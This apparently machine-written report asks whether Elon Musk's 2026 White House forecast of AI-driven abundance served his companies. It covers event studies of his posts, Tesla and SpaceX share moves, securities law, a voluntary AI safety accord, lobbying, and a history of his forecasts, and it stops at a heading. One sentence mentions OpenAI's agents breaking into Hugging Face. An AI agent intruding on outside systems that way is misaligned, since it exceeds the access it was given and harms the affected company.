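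### Do his words move prices?

Researchers have tried to answer this with event studies, which compare a share's return after an event with the return it would probably have had anyway. If Tesla normally rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%, but rises 4% on one such day, the extra 2.5 percentage points are its "abnormal return". A single abnormal return is weak evidence that the event moved the price, though a pattern across many events might be stronger evidence.

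The most relevant study is by Cunha, Lobão and Alves (2025), in *Social Media, Market Regulation and CEO Influence*. They collected 3,158 of Musk's Twitter posts from 2012 to 2021, of which 943 were about Tesla. He posted so often that the effects would have overlapped, so they kept only the first Tesla post of each month, and only if no other came within five days on either side, which left 33 events.

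Tesla's abnormal return over the five trading days starting with the post was statistically significant in six of the 33 cases, three up and three down. The threshold was loose enough that chance alone would produce about three such results. Cunha and colleagues concluded that the posts had no significant effect on the share price and that nobody could reliably make money by trading on them.

On the day of the post, however, 15 of the 33 events had significant abnormal returns under one of the study's two models, more than four times what chance would produce, and 11 of the 15 were rises. This would be hard to explain if the posts had no effect at all. But many of them announced products or results, and that news could have moved the price whoever announced it. The largest rise was 13%, on 25 February 2014, the day Morgan Stanley more than doubled its price target for Tesla.

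Cunha and colleagues also acknowledge that the study covers so few days per event that it could miss a weak effect. They tested all 2,420 trading days as well and found no link between posting and abnormal returns, but the test's figures are inconsistent. The result implies abnormal returns on at least a quarter of days, while they count only 202 such days, or about one in twelve.

Other evidence shows that Musk can move a price when he says something specific. In August 2018, he posted that he might take Tesla private, and the shares rose about 6%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged him with fraud the next month. When he added "#bitcoin" to his Twitter profile in 2021, bitcoin gained 6% more than expected within half an hour and 19% within seven hours, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *The Musk Effect* (2021). His post "One word: Doge" lifted the cryptocurrency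 dogecoin by 17% in an hour. Four other posts in the same study had little or no effect.

Cryptocurrencies are an extreme case because they have no profits to anchor their price, whereas Tesla's profits supported a small part of its market value in September 2026. Musk's behaviour has affected Tesla too. *The Effect of CEO Public Behaviour on the Company's Valuation* examined very short-term trading in late 2023, after a series of controversial statements by Musk, and found sudden jumps in Tesla's share price that were too large to be ordinary fluctuation.

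None of these studies tested a general forecast like the one at the White House, and an event study isn't well suited to testing one. Prices react to news, and Musk had predicted abundance many times before. If years of such predictions had gradually led investors to expect a great deal from robots, the effect would already be in the price and wouldn't show up on any particular day. Even traders who don't believe Musk could add to the effect, because they have a reason to buy first if they expect others to get excited.

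### The days around the forecast

Tesla's shares fell on the day Musk spoke, while SpaceX's rose:

| Change in price | Tesla | SpaceX | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | −3.94% | −2.16% | −0.77% | −0.92% |
| 29 September (the forecast) | down over 1% | +2.59% | −0.17% | −0.09% |
| 30 September | slightly up | up over 1% | −0.25% | +0.24% |
| 2 October | +4.65% | +7.35% | +0.73% | +1.19% |

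界面's *美股三大指数均小幅收跌，AI硬件股普涨* (2026) reports SpaceX's rise on 29 September. 钛媒体's *美股收盘：纳指、标普500指数三季度均涨逾2%* reports the moves on 30 September and that Tesla lost over 15% in the quarter. 钛媒体 also reported the falls on 28 September.

Musk spoke in the afternoon, after most of that day's trading, so the day's share prices are weak evidence of his influence. SpaceX's could be cited as a sign that his talk of superintelligence had an effect, and Tesla's as a sign that it had none. The next day is a slightly better test. Tesla fell nearly 2% to $346.43 early on 30 September, its lowest price in almost a month, according to 东方财富网's *纳指深夜涨超280点 光通信股下挫 康宁跌超3% 黄金白银冲高回落 国际油价涨超2%* (2026). It then recovered and ended the day slightly up. That small gain doesn't suggest that investors took his predictions of robot-driven wealth as major good news.

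There was also a lot of other news. Tesla disclosed $30 billion of new credit lines on 29 September, and *Tesla takes on $30 billion in credit as it approaches unprofitability* (Dow, 2026) connected them to its falling profits and rising investment. *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the SEC had allowed Tesla to run a programme that automatically votes small investors' shares the way the board recommends, ahead of a possible vote on the SpaceX merger. xAI opened a new product for public testing. Bond yields were at their highest in decades. The president had also just told AI companies to police themselves, and this may have pleased their shareholders more than Musk's statements did.

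Tesla's shares made their biggest move of the week on 2 October, rising from $354.11 to $370.59, according to Rich (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Up 4.7%*. That morning Tesla had reported third-quarter deliveries about 5% above analysts' expectations. Although most of Tesla's market value depends on expectations about its future, its shares still responded strongly to the number of cars it had sold.

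Even without the competing news, two days would be too few to show an effect. Tesla's price often moves 3% in a day for no obvious reason. If a speech by Musk added 1% on average, researchers would need about 36 similar speeches, all on otherwise quiet days, to distinguish the effect from ordinary price movements. A 1% rise would be worth more than $2 billion to Musk, so he could gain a great deal from his speeches without anyone being able to prove it from the price.

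### What the law allows

Investors who lose money on a company's optimistic forecast usually can't sue over it. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is generally protected if it identifies a forward-looking statement as one and lists the important things that might go wrong. Even without a proper warning, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Congress wanted companies to be able to discuss their plans without being sued every time a plan went badly.

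The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It excludes statements made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public, which matters for anything SpaceX predicted when it listed in June 2026. It also doesn't cover claims about the present that investors can check, such as "we have a thousand robots working in our factory."

Courts separately reject claims over puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. For example, a company that says its future is bright or its products are amazing hasn't promised anything measurable.

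Tesla has benefited from these rules before. In 2017, Musk and the company said they were on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but they fell far short. Shareholders sued, but in January 2021 a federal appeals court in California ruled that the law protected the target as a forward-looking statement. Musk's weekly targets for Optimus are very similar.

Shareholders brought another case in 2023 over Musk's claims about self-driving. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed it in September 2024. She found that the law protected the statements about future plans and that the shareholders hadn't adequately shown the other statements to be false, but she allowed them to file a revised complaint.

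Car owners who sued under consumer law have done better. They sued partly over Tesla's claim that its cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. Another judge in the same court let part of that case go ahead in 2024, and in August 2025 she allowed Californian buyers to sue as a group. Tesla's claim about hardware already in the car is much easier to test than a prediction about when the car will drive itself.

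Musk's 2018 posts about taking Tesla private got him into trouble for a similar reason, because "funding secured" was a statement about the present. To settle with the SEC, he and Tesla paid $20 million each, and he stepped down as chairman. Shareholders also sued over the posts. The judge had already ruled that the posts were untrue, but a jury cleared Musk in 2023.

A shareholder would have a very weak case against Musk over the White House forecast. The forecast was general and gave no date, and the shareholder would have to show that Musk knew abundance was not the most likely outcome. Musk would take a greater legal risk by telling investors how many Optimus robots were already doing useful work.

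## What Musk's companies stood to gain from the government

Unlike investors, a government can refuse Musk's companies a permit for a data centre, tax robots that replace workers, or require developers to prove that an AI model is safe before selling it. Musk gave his forecast beside the president five weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

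People's views on slowing AI down depend partly on what they expect from it. Those who expect it mostly to take away their jobs would see a slowdown as protection, while those who expect it to soon give everyone better medical care than Musk gets today would see each year of delay as a year that patients go without that care.

But someone who expects abundance can also favour delaying AI. Suppose the good outcome has an 80% chance and would last 50 years. Waiting a year loses a fiftieth of the benefit, so the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance to about 82%. Musk's forecast is therefore a much stronger argument against stopping AI altogether than against spending an extra year on safety.

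### The accord

Trump and senior figures from six companies signed the voluntary accord. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk for xAI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

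1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into outside systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
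4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open whether the steps could later become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

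In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

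The accord requires little of xAI. If the outside audits cost $100 million a year, a deliberately high guess, that would be about 0.3% of the annual revenue of SpaceX's AI segment at its third-quarter rate. The fourth layer is also weaker at xAI than it sounds, because Musk can choose a majority of SpaceX's directors and so could have a large say over who sits on the "independent" committee.

But signing didn't protect xAI from lawsuits. OpenAI already faced a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a similar accident with Grok could lead to one against SpaceX.

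Tesla did not sign the accord, and the risks Mascellino lists don't include a robot injuring someone. The accord therefore has no obvious effect on Optimus, unless it helps persuade Congress that AI in general needs no new laws.

### The vow and the data centres

Before Musk spoke that day, Trump had already promised at the America.gov launch to "never stifle the growth" of AI, and the executives had signed the accord by the time they faced reporters. Musk's forecast can't have produced either result, though it may have helped to win support for them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Musk's 94 seconds of remarks were a good example of projecting optimism.

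The vow is a statement of intent, and it matters because Trump could veto a bill. Duball reports that he continued to oppose federal legislation while Congress was deadlocked. But the vow doesn't bind the states, which were passing their own AI laws, or the local officials who decide on many permits.

Local opposition was probably the more immediate problem for xAI. Communities across the country were objecting to data centres over their electricity use and its effect on bills. Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to cut energy costs, and he promised "massive contributions to communities". He gave no amounts in the remarks that Rugaber and colleagues and The Straits Times reported.

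xAI had made a more specific promise in March 2026, when it joined Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle and OpenAI in signing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The companies undertook to find their own power or expand existing plants, and to pay for upgrades to the grid, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. Like the September accord, the pledge has no legal force. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group, doubted that anyone could build the plants fast enough.

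Keeping such a promise would cost SpaceX much less than a delay. Electricity for its 1.4 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $740 million a year at an illustrative price of 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent. If protests delayed capacity on that scale by one month, SpaceX would lose more revenue than the year's electricity would cost.

Tesla could benefit from the same pledge by selling batteries. A data centre with its own power plant needs something to smooth out sudden changes in demand, and SpaceX already buys Tesla's Megapacks for such sites. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that Trump told the companies to use fossil fuels and forget about wind, which he called "worthless". Batteries are also useful alongside gas turbines, so Tesla could still benefit if the companies did as he said.

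### Federal decisions with money at stake

Washington had already made several decisions that affected xAI or Optimus more directly than anything signed at the lunch:

| Date | Decision | Figure | Business affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon gives xAI a contract to develop AI for defence, alongside similar ones for three rivals | Up to $200 million | xAI |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump orders agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres | Projects of at least $500 million, or over 100 megawatts | xAI |
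| 2 September 2025 | The Commerce Department opens a national-security investigation into imported robots, industrial machinery and their parts | 270 days to report | Optimus |
| 25 September 2025 | The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, agrees a price for Grok | 42 cents per agency, until March 2027 | xAI |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces that it will add Grok to its internal AI platform | About 3 million potential users | xAI |
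| March 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Seven companies, no fixed sum | xAI, Tesla's batteries |

The contracts are tiny by SpaceX's standards. The Pentagon contract pays at most $200 million, an amount the AI segment took in every two and a half days in the third quarter of 2026. The other deal, at 42 cents per agency, brings in almost nothing. It is valuable because it gets civil servants used to Grok before the price goes up. OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for a dollar for the same reason.

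xAI's best-known permit dispute involved local and federal clean-air rules. At its first big data centre, in Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. The county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency, under an administration friendly to Musk, issued a rule that rejected a general exemption for portable turbines, a decision his business would not have wanted.

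A tariff could help or hurt Optimus, depending on what it covers. Suppose the Commerce Department's investigation led to a 25% tariff on everything in its scope. A Chinese humanoid that costs $20,000 to import would cost $5,000 more, which would protect Tesla from cheaper rivals such as Unitree. But if Tesla imported $8,000 of parts for each Optimus, each robot would cost $2,000 more to build, and Tesla would also pay more for foreign machines to equip its factories. Tesla would benefit most from a tariff that covered finished robots but exempted motors, gears and magnets.

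Optimus's motors need rare-earth magnets. In April 2025, during the tariff war with Washington, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made with them. Musk told investors that month that the requirement had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets wouldn't be used in weapons. Optimus therefore depends partly on good relations between the two governments, while xAI gains from Trump's view of AI as a race that America must win. Musk attended the White House state dinner for President Xi five days before the lunch with Trump, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

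The federal government had much less policy on robots specifically. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told officials to look into supply problems for American makers of robots and drones, but gave them no budget for it. In December 2025, Politico reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was meeting the heads of robotics companies and that the administration was considering an executive order. Large-scale federal purchases would be worth a great deal to Tesla, since a robot delivered to an agency would presumably count towards the million robots in Musk's pay award.

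### Lobbying on the record

Musk's companies have made specific requests of the government, not all of them for fewer rules. In March 2025, Tesla wrote to the US trade representative that some parts were difficult or impossible to source in the United States, and asked for caution on tariffs. That September, it urged the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its emissions standards for cars, which Tesla profited from by selling regulatory credits. The agency repealed the standards in February 2026.

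xAI has gone to court against regulation. In December 2025, it sued to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, and argued that this would give away trade secrets. Together these cases suggest that Musk's companies judge each rule by its effect on them, as most companies do.

Musk also has unusual access to the government. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. The Straits Times reported that the programme for that morning's America.gov launch listed SpaceX as a sponsor, along with Google, Meta and the investment firm 8VC. Brockman and his wife also paid for goodwill, giving $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

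Musk has not always got what he wanted through his access to the government. He publicly attacked the 2025 tax and spending bill, but Congress passed it. The law ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars and removed fines that had given other carmakers a reason to buy Tesla's regulatory credits.

None of this shows that Musk asked for the accord to be voluntary, or that he offered his forecast in return for something. He did not ask the government for anything in the remarks reporters quoted from 29 September. The claim that he was lobbying that afternoon is an inference from his interests and the setting.

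### "Dario is right"

Musk's post on X 17 days earlier also complicates the inference. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

Musk's call to slow down conflicted with Trump's position. In mid-September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and he told the United Nations that America "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. If Musk had wanted only to please Trump and prevent regulation, he would have stayed out of the argument. But his three-word statement didn't specify how much to slow down, for how long, or whether the law should require it.

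He may well have meant it. In March 2023, he signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. In August 2024, he backed a California bill that would have required safety plans from every developer of very expensive models, including xAI. The governor vetoed the bill. But Musk was already setting up xAI when he signed the 2023 letter, so his worry about the AI race has not stopped him from competing in it.

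The less flattering explanation is that xAI was behind. If the leaders are six months ahead and pause for six months while xAI keeps working, xAI can catch up. This works only if the slowdown restricts the leaders more than xAI, because an equal pause would leave the gap unchanged.

Whether a company was behind doesn't predict the other executives' positions very well. Amodei and Altman ran two of the leading laboratories, and both wanted to slow down. Zuckerberg's Meta was also behind, but he rejected a collective slowdown and argued that each laboratory should set a pace at which it could train its models safely.

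Musk also had a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, because it might reduce what Anthropic and Google need to rent from SpaceX. Huang, who sells the chips and has played down fears of runaway AI, has a similar interest. Musk's endorsement of Amodei therefore went against the interests of a large part of his own business, which makes it somewhat more believable that real concern was part of his motive. The endorsement also makes it hard to treat his White House forecast as simply a plea for deregulation, since he could expect abundance and still want the industry to reach it more slowly.

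## When Musk has predicted abundance before

By February 2017, Musk was predicting that automation would bring abundance. Tesla announced Optimus four and a half years later, so he can't have invented the idea to sell the robot. But he has predicted greater abundance since he started building robots and AI, and he often repeats the forecast at his companies' events, so readers may reasonably ask whether he makes it when he has something to sell.

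### Before there was a robot

In November 2016, Musk told CNBC there was "a pretty good chance" automation would lead to a universal basic income. "I'm not sure what else one would do," he said (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*).

He returned to the subject three months later at the World Government Summit in Dubai, where he said that robots would do more and more jobs better than people and that almost everything would get very cheap. But he stressed that these were "not things I wish will happen" (quoted in full by the Basic Income Earth Network, 2017). He thought it would be harder to give people without work a sense of meaning than to give them an income. He also urged governments to watch AI closely, according to the organisers' own account, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (World Government Summit, 2017).

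Musk already had some business interest in automation when he made these forecasts, because Tesla was developing self-driving cars and trying to automate its factories. He also had business pending both times. The CNBC interview came 13 days before Tesla's shareholders voted on buying the solar company SolarCity. *Elon Musk Tries to Sell the Tesla, SolarCity Deal* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) reported that he had defended the deal to analysts the same week as the interview. In Dubai, he announced that Tesla was taking orders for two of its cars in the United Arab Emirates. Neither piece of business depended on whether governments would one day pay a basic income, so the timing is weak evidence that he made the forecast to help either one.

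Musk still spoke of a basic income when he announced Tesla's robot in August 2021. According to Business Insider, he said physical work would become "a choice", so people would need such an income in the long term. "But not right now," he added, because the robot didn't work yet, Inverse reported. In *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* (Morris, 2021), Daniel Ives, a Wedbush analyst who is usually among Tesla's keenest supporters, called the robot a "head-scratcher" that would further agitate investors.

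### The occasions

In the table, "company" means a Tesla event or document, "investors" means an occasion when shareholders were voting, and "public" means an interview or forum that Musk's companies didn't run.

| Date and occasion | Kind | Prediction | Time frame | Business at hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, CNBC interview | Public | Probably a universal basic income | None | SolarCity vote 13 days later |
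| February 2017, Dubai summit of government leaders | Public | Abundance, very cheap goods, a necessary basic income | None | Tesla starts taking orders in the UAE |
| August 2021, Tesla AI Day | Company | Physical work a choice, with a basic income | "Long term" | Robot announced |
| September 2022, Tesla AI Day, mostly staff | Company | "A future of abundance" without poverty | Robot ready in three to five years | Prototype shown, engineers recruited |
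| November 2023, London, with Rishi Sunak | Public | No job needed, universal high income | None | xAI's first model announced the next day |
| May 2024, Viva Technology, Paris | Public | Universal high income, no shortages | None | Tesla's shareholder meeting the next month |
| March 2025, Tesla staff meeting, streamed on X | Company | "Sustainable abundance", anything you want | None; 50,000 robots in 2026 | Falling shares, calls to replace Musk |
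| 1 September 2025, Tesla's master plan | Company | Optimus to become about 80% of Tesla's value | "Eventually" | Board grants his pay award two days later |
| 6 November 2025, Tesla pay vote | Investors | "Sustainable Abundance" requires keeping Musk | None | The award itself |
| November 2025, US-Saudi Investment Forum, Washington | Public | Work optional, money eventually irrelevant | 10 to 20 years for work | xAI data centre in Saudi Arabia |
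| January 2026, World Economic Forum, Davos | Public | "Abundance for all", a robot for everyone | AI smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031 | SpaceX buys xAI 11 days later |
| April 2026, Tesla's annual report | Company | "A world of amazing abundance" | None | SpaceX lists in June |
| 29 September 2026, White House | Public | Universal high income, jobs will change | None | Safety accord; Tesla's delivery figures three days later |
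| 3 December 2026, Tesla shareholder meeting | Investors | Universal high income, almost anything people want | Optimus at scale around the end of 2027 | Advisory pay vote, merger talks |

The entries for the pay vote and the annual report are Tesla's words, not Musk's. Half of the 14 occasions were public, which suggests he doesn't save the forecast for customers and shareholders. But the last column is filled in for nearly every row, including those from before Optimus.

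### At company events

Musk billed the robot's unveiling in September 2022 as a way to recruit engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022). DW's *Musk's new humanoid disappoints robot experts* (2022) described the crowd as mostly Tesla employees. He promised the crowd "a future where there is no poverty", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *No Terminator*. Musk also needed to persuade engineers to work for him, though persuading them wouldn't raise the share price directly.

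Musk had infuriated investors that January by calling Optimus the most important new product in development, Hetzner and Kahn (2022) reported in *Elon Musk plans to put an Optimus robot in every home*. Many professional investors thought he was distracting people from late products such as Tesla's electric lorry, which was already about three years behind schedule. Drawing attention away from delays is also a commercial motive, but it doesn't seem to have worked on these investors at that point.

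The March 2025 staff meeting is much better evidence for the suspicion. Vandals were attacking Tesla cars, some investors wanted a new chief executive, and the shares had fallen to about $230. Musk called the meeting at short notice and streamed it to the public. He said people would "literally just have anything you want", and that this "will indeed be the case" even though it sounded impossible. He said this abundance would come from an Optimus in every household, running on a Tesla battery and solar roof, and that only Tesla could build such robots in large numbers.

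Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla's CEO Elon Musk returns to rally his troops*, noted that Musk had never before publicly linked Tesla's old mission of sustainable energy with its new one of "sustainable abundance". Musk made the forecast, discussed the robot and reassured investors in a single speech. Ives, who had been unimpressed by the robot in 2021, welcomed the meeting as important "hand holding" for investors.

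Tesla then made the same phrase part of its case for paying Musk. It published its master plan two days before the board granted him a 12-tranche award. A board can hardly design such an award in two days, so the directors must have been working on it while Tesla finished the plan. That autumn, Tesla told shareholders that it needed Musk to reach "Sustainable Abundance". Whatever Musk believed, Tesla was using the promise of abundance to win a vote that would benefit him.

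Modern Robotics & A.I. describes Tesla's shareholder meetings as usually "part vote, part sales pitch". In December 2026, Musk told shareholders that superintelligence combined with humanoid robots was the only path he could foresee to a good future, according to 凤凰网. The Chinese portal Sina reported that he also said he wanted *Star Trek* and not *The Terminator*, and that he did not mention the SpaceX merger in his speech. The pay vote was only advisory, so he had less to gain from the votes than a year earlier.

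### In public forums

In London in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, asked Musk about jobs after hosting a summit on AI safety. Musk replied that "there will come a point where no job is needed", and Sunak said he believed work gave people purpose, according to Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*.

He was also much more cautious than he would later be with Tesla's staff. Taylor (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* that he called AI a "magic genie" and pointed out that stories about genies usually end badly. The Star's *Elon Musk issues warning about ‘humanoid robots’ in AI ‘age of abundance’* (2023) adds that he warned of humanoid robots chasing people, at a time when Tesla was developing its own.

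The next day, Musk announced that xAI would release its first model to a small group, and he called it the best in existence "in some important respects" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk's AI startup is about to release its tech*). Calling AI the most disruptive force in history makes an AI company sound important, but someone advertising a new model would probably have left out the remark about the genie.

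The US-Saudi forum is harder to separate from business, because it was an investment forum and Musk used it to announce that xAI would build a large data centre in Saudi Arabia.

At Davos, Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, interviewed Musk and remarked that Tesla's shares had returned 43% a year since the company listed. Musk gave the end of 2027 as his date for selling Optimus and said that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, PPC Land reported. SpaceX, whose plans included orbital data centres, sold shares to the public less than five months later.

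Fink pressed him on how the gains would reach most people. Musk answered that AI companies would want as many customers as possible and that AI was getting cheaper every year. This was a fuller answer than he gave at the White House, and it is fairly persuasive about access to AI itself, since a chatbot that costs almost nothing to run can serve nearly everyone. But his answer doesn't explain how someone without a wage would pay for a house or the land under it.

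### How the claim changed

Musk spoke of a universal basic income in 2016, 2017 and 2021, but by November 2023 he was speaking of a universal high income. Optimus can't fully explain the change, because he still said "basic" on the day he announced the robot in 2021. Between then and November 2023, ChatGPT was released, AI improved a lot, and Musk founded xAI. He may have had good reasons to become more optimistic, but he may also have noticed that "high income" sounds more appealing than "basic income", which suggests compensation for losing a job.

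The newer promise may partly be a better name for the old one, because in 2017 Musk already expected almost everything to become very cheap. If prices fell by 90%, a basic income of $1,000 a month would buy what $120,000 a year buys now, which most people would call a high income.

Musk's message about jobs was gentler at the White House than at the Saudi forum. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, reports that he told the forum people would work only if they felt like it within 10 to 20 years, just as some people grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. Ten months later, he told reporters that jobs would change, as they always had. Hilotin reads this as a claim about the transition, during which employers might still want plenty of workers. The two statements are compatible, because jobs could change for a decade or two and then become optional. But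 five weeks before an election, he gave worried voters only the more reassuring one. He doesn't always soften his message beside politicians, and told Sunak plainly that nobody would need a job.

His medical example changed less. On a podcast in January 2026, he predicted medical care better than the president receives. At the White House, with the president beside him, he said it would be better than what anyone present receives.

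Musk's most extreme version of the prediction is that money will "stop being relevant". At the Saudi forum, he guessed that this would happen if AI and robots keep improving for long enough, and he cited the Culture novels by Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines help to run a society without money. This is a bad sales pitch to investors, because a share is a claim on future profits, and any profits Tesla made after money stopped mattering would be worthless to them.

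The guess also looks inconsistent with the enormous pay award that Tesla's shareholders had approved that same month, though Musk had wanted the award partly for its voting power, and control over millions of robots would still matter in a world without money.

### How much the timing can show

Tesla usually publishes its delivery figures about two days after a quarter ends and its full results about three weeks later. Treating a forecast as suspicious if it falls within two weeks of either date would cover just over half the year. Including shareholder meetings, product launches, SpaceX's fundraising and new Grok models would cover much of the rest. It is therefore unsurprising to find that Musk had business pending when he predicted abundance.

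The list of occasions is also biased. Reporters are more likely to write about a forecast when Musk makes it at a large event, and anyone compiling a list afterwards remembers the striking cases. The list also leaves out company events at which he never mentioned abundance. A fairer test would start with every public appearance over several years. One person would mark those in which he predicted abundance, and another, who hadn't seen the marks, would note whether a sale or vote was pending. If he predicted abundance in the same share of appearances whether or not a sale or vote was pending, the timing would be no evidence of a commercial motive.

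His wording is better evidence than the dates. He was certain in front of Tesla's staff and said only Tesla could deliver the result. He was hopeful but hedged in London, and he was very confident at the White House but apparently didn't name a product. This suggests that he adjusts the forecast to his audience, as most speakers do, and is most certain when his own company's staff need reassurance. It doesn't show that he disbelieves any version of the forecast.

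The dates also fit the opposite explanation, that Musk expected robots to take over most work and decided to build them for that reason. Asked in August 2021 why Tesla should make a humanoid, he said that "if we don't, someone else would", Hetzner and Kahn reported. If that explanation is right, the forecasts and the products would keep appearing together because both came from the same belief, even if Tesla later found that belief useful for winning a vote.

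## What critics, analysts and defenders said about his motives

Hardly anyone seems to have accused Musk of promoting his businesses at the White House on 29 September 2026. Critics had made that accusation two months earlier, after he told The Economist that money wouldn't matter in 2036. In September, most published doubts were about whether ordinary people would get any of the abundance.

### The response in September

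The reporter who interrupted Musk asked about people without jobs. Stanciuc raised the same doubt, citing figures on American healthcare, which cost $14,775 a person in 2024. That was almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, yet Americans live about 3.7 years less. Diet, guns and car crashes explain part of the gap, but the United States already has some of the best medicine in the world, and many Americans can't afford it. Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*, also described the transition and the fair sharing of the benefits as uncertain.

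Aronoff (2026) was much harsher. In *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, published in The New Republic, she wrote that Trump and the technology executives shared a "sense of total impunity". She was criticizing the president's promise to the industry, not Musk's forecast or his shares. In *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, a November post on a personal blog, Rajan (2026) grouped Musk with other technology bosses who have promised or praised some kind of income for everyone.

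Critics may have said little about Musk's motives because the forecast was already old and there was bigger news that day, including the safety accord and the renaming of AI. Musk also named no product in the remarks that reporters printed. None of this rules out a commercial motive.

### The forecast as a sales pitch

Musk argued in the July interview that people want money only to buy goods and services, so it will lose its purpose once machines make more of both than anyone can consume. Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, laughed and pointed out that SpaceX's investors, who had bought their shares from the company the month before, probably expected money to matter in ten years, according to *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?* (Novak, 2026).

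The technology journalist Lance Ulanoff made the fullest accusation a few days later, in TechRadar's *Elon Musk's age of abundance is an AI pipe dream*. He called Musk a "charlatan" and argued that the promise directly benefits Musk, SpaceX and Tesla, because Musk makes more money as more people believe in AI and robots. Others had already made milder versions of the point. In February, EVXL's *Elon Musk’s “Sustainable Abundance” Vision Promises a World Without Work* (2026) observed that "the vision is the pitch" for people who own Tesla shares as a bet on robots, although the vision comes with no delivery date or estimate of what each robot would earn. The Daily Economy is a free-market publication that could be expected to like entrepreneurs, but its *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* also found that the vision "dovetails neatly" with his businesses.

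Musk himself supplied better evidence for the accusation than any of them did. In November 2025, on the day Tesla's shareholders approved his pay award, he spoke to them about ending poverty and giving everyone excellent medical care. According to The Post Millennial, he said there was "actually only one way to do that", and it was Optimus. More than a billion people have left extreme poverty since 1990 without humanoid robots, so "only one way" is hard to defend, though it makes sense as a claim about a product, addressed to the people voting on his pay.

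Musk's remark about money is the best reply to the charge that he was promoting Tesla's shares, because a careful salesman would have left it out. Tesla was worth $1.39 trillion on 29 September. If profits stopped mattering after ten years, an investor who wanted a 12% annual return would need Tesla to earn about $246 billion in each of those years, starting immediately. Its operating profit over the previous four reported quarters was $4.4 billion. Anyone who believed everything Musk told The Economist should therefore have sold the shares.

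But probably few investors do this calculation. They can take the robots seriously, ignore the part about money and buy the shares. So the remark suggests that Musk doesn't choose every sentence for its effect on the share price, but it doesn't make the forecast less useful to him.

A sales pitch can also be sincere and come true. In 2006 Musk published a plan to sell an expensive electric sports car and use the proceeds to develop cheaper models. The plan was advertising for Tesla, then a tiny company with a product few people wanted, and Tesla later carried it out.

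### Who would own the robots?

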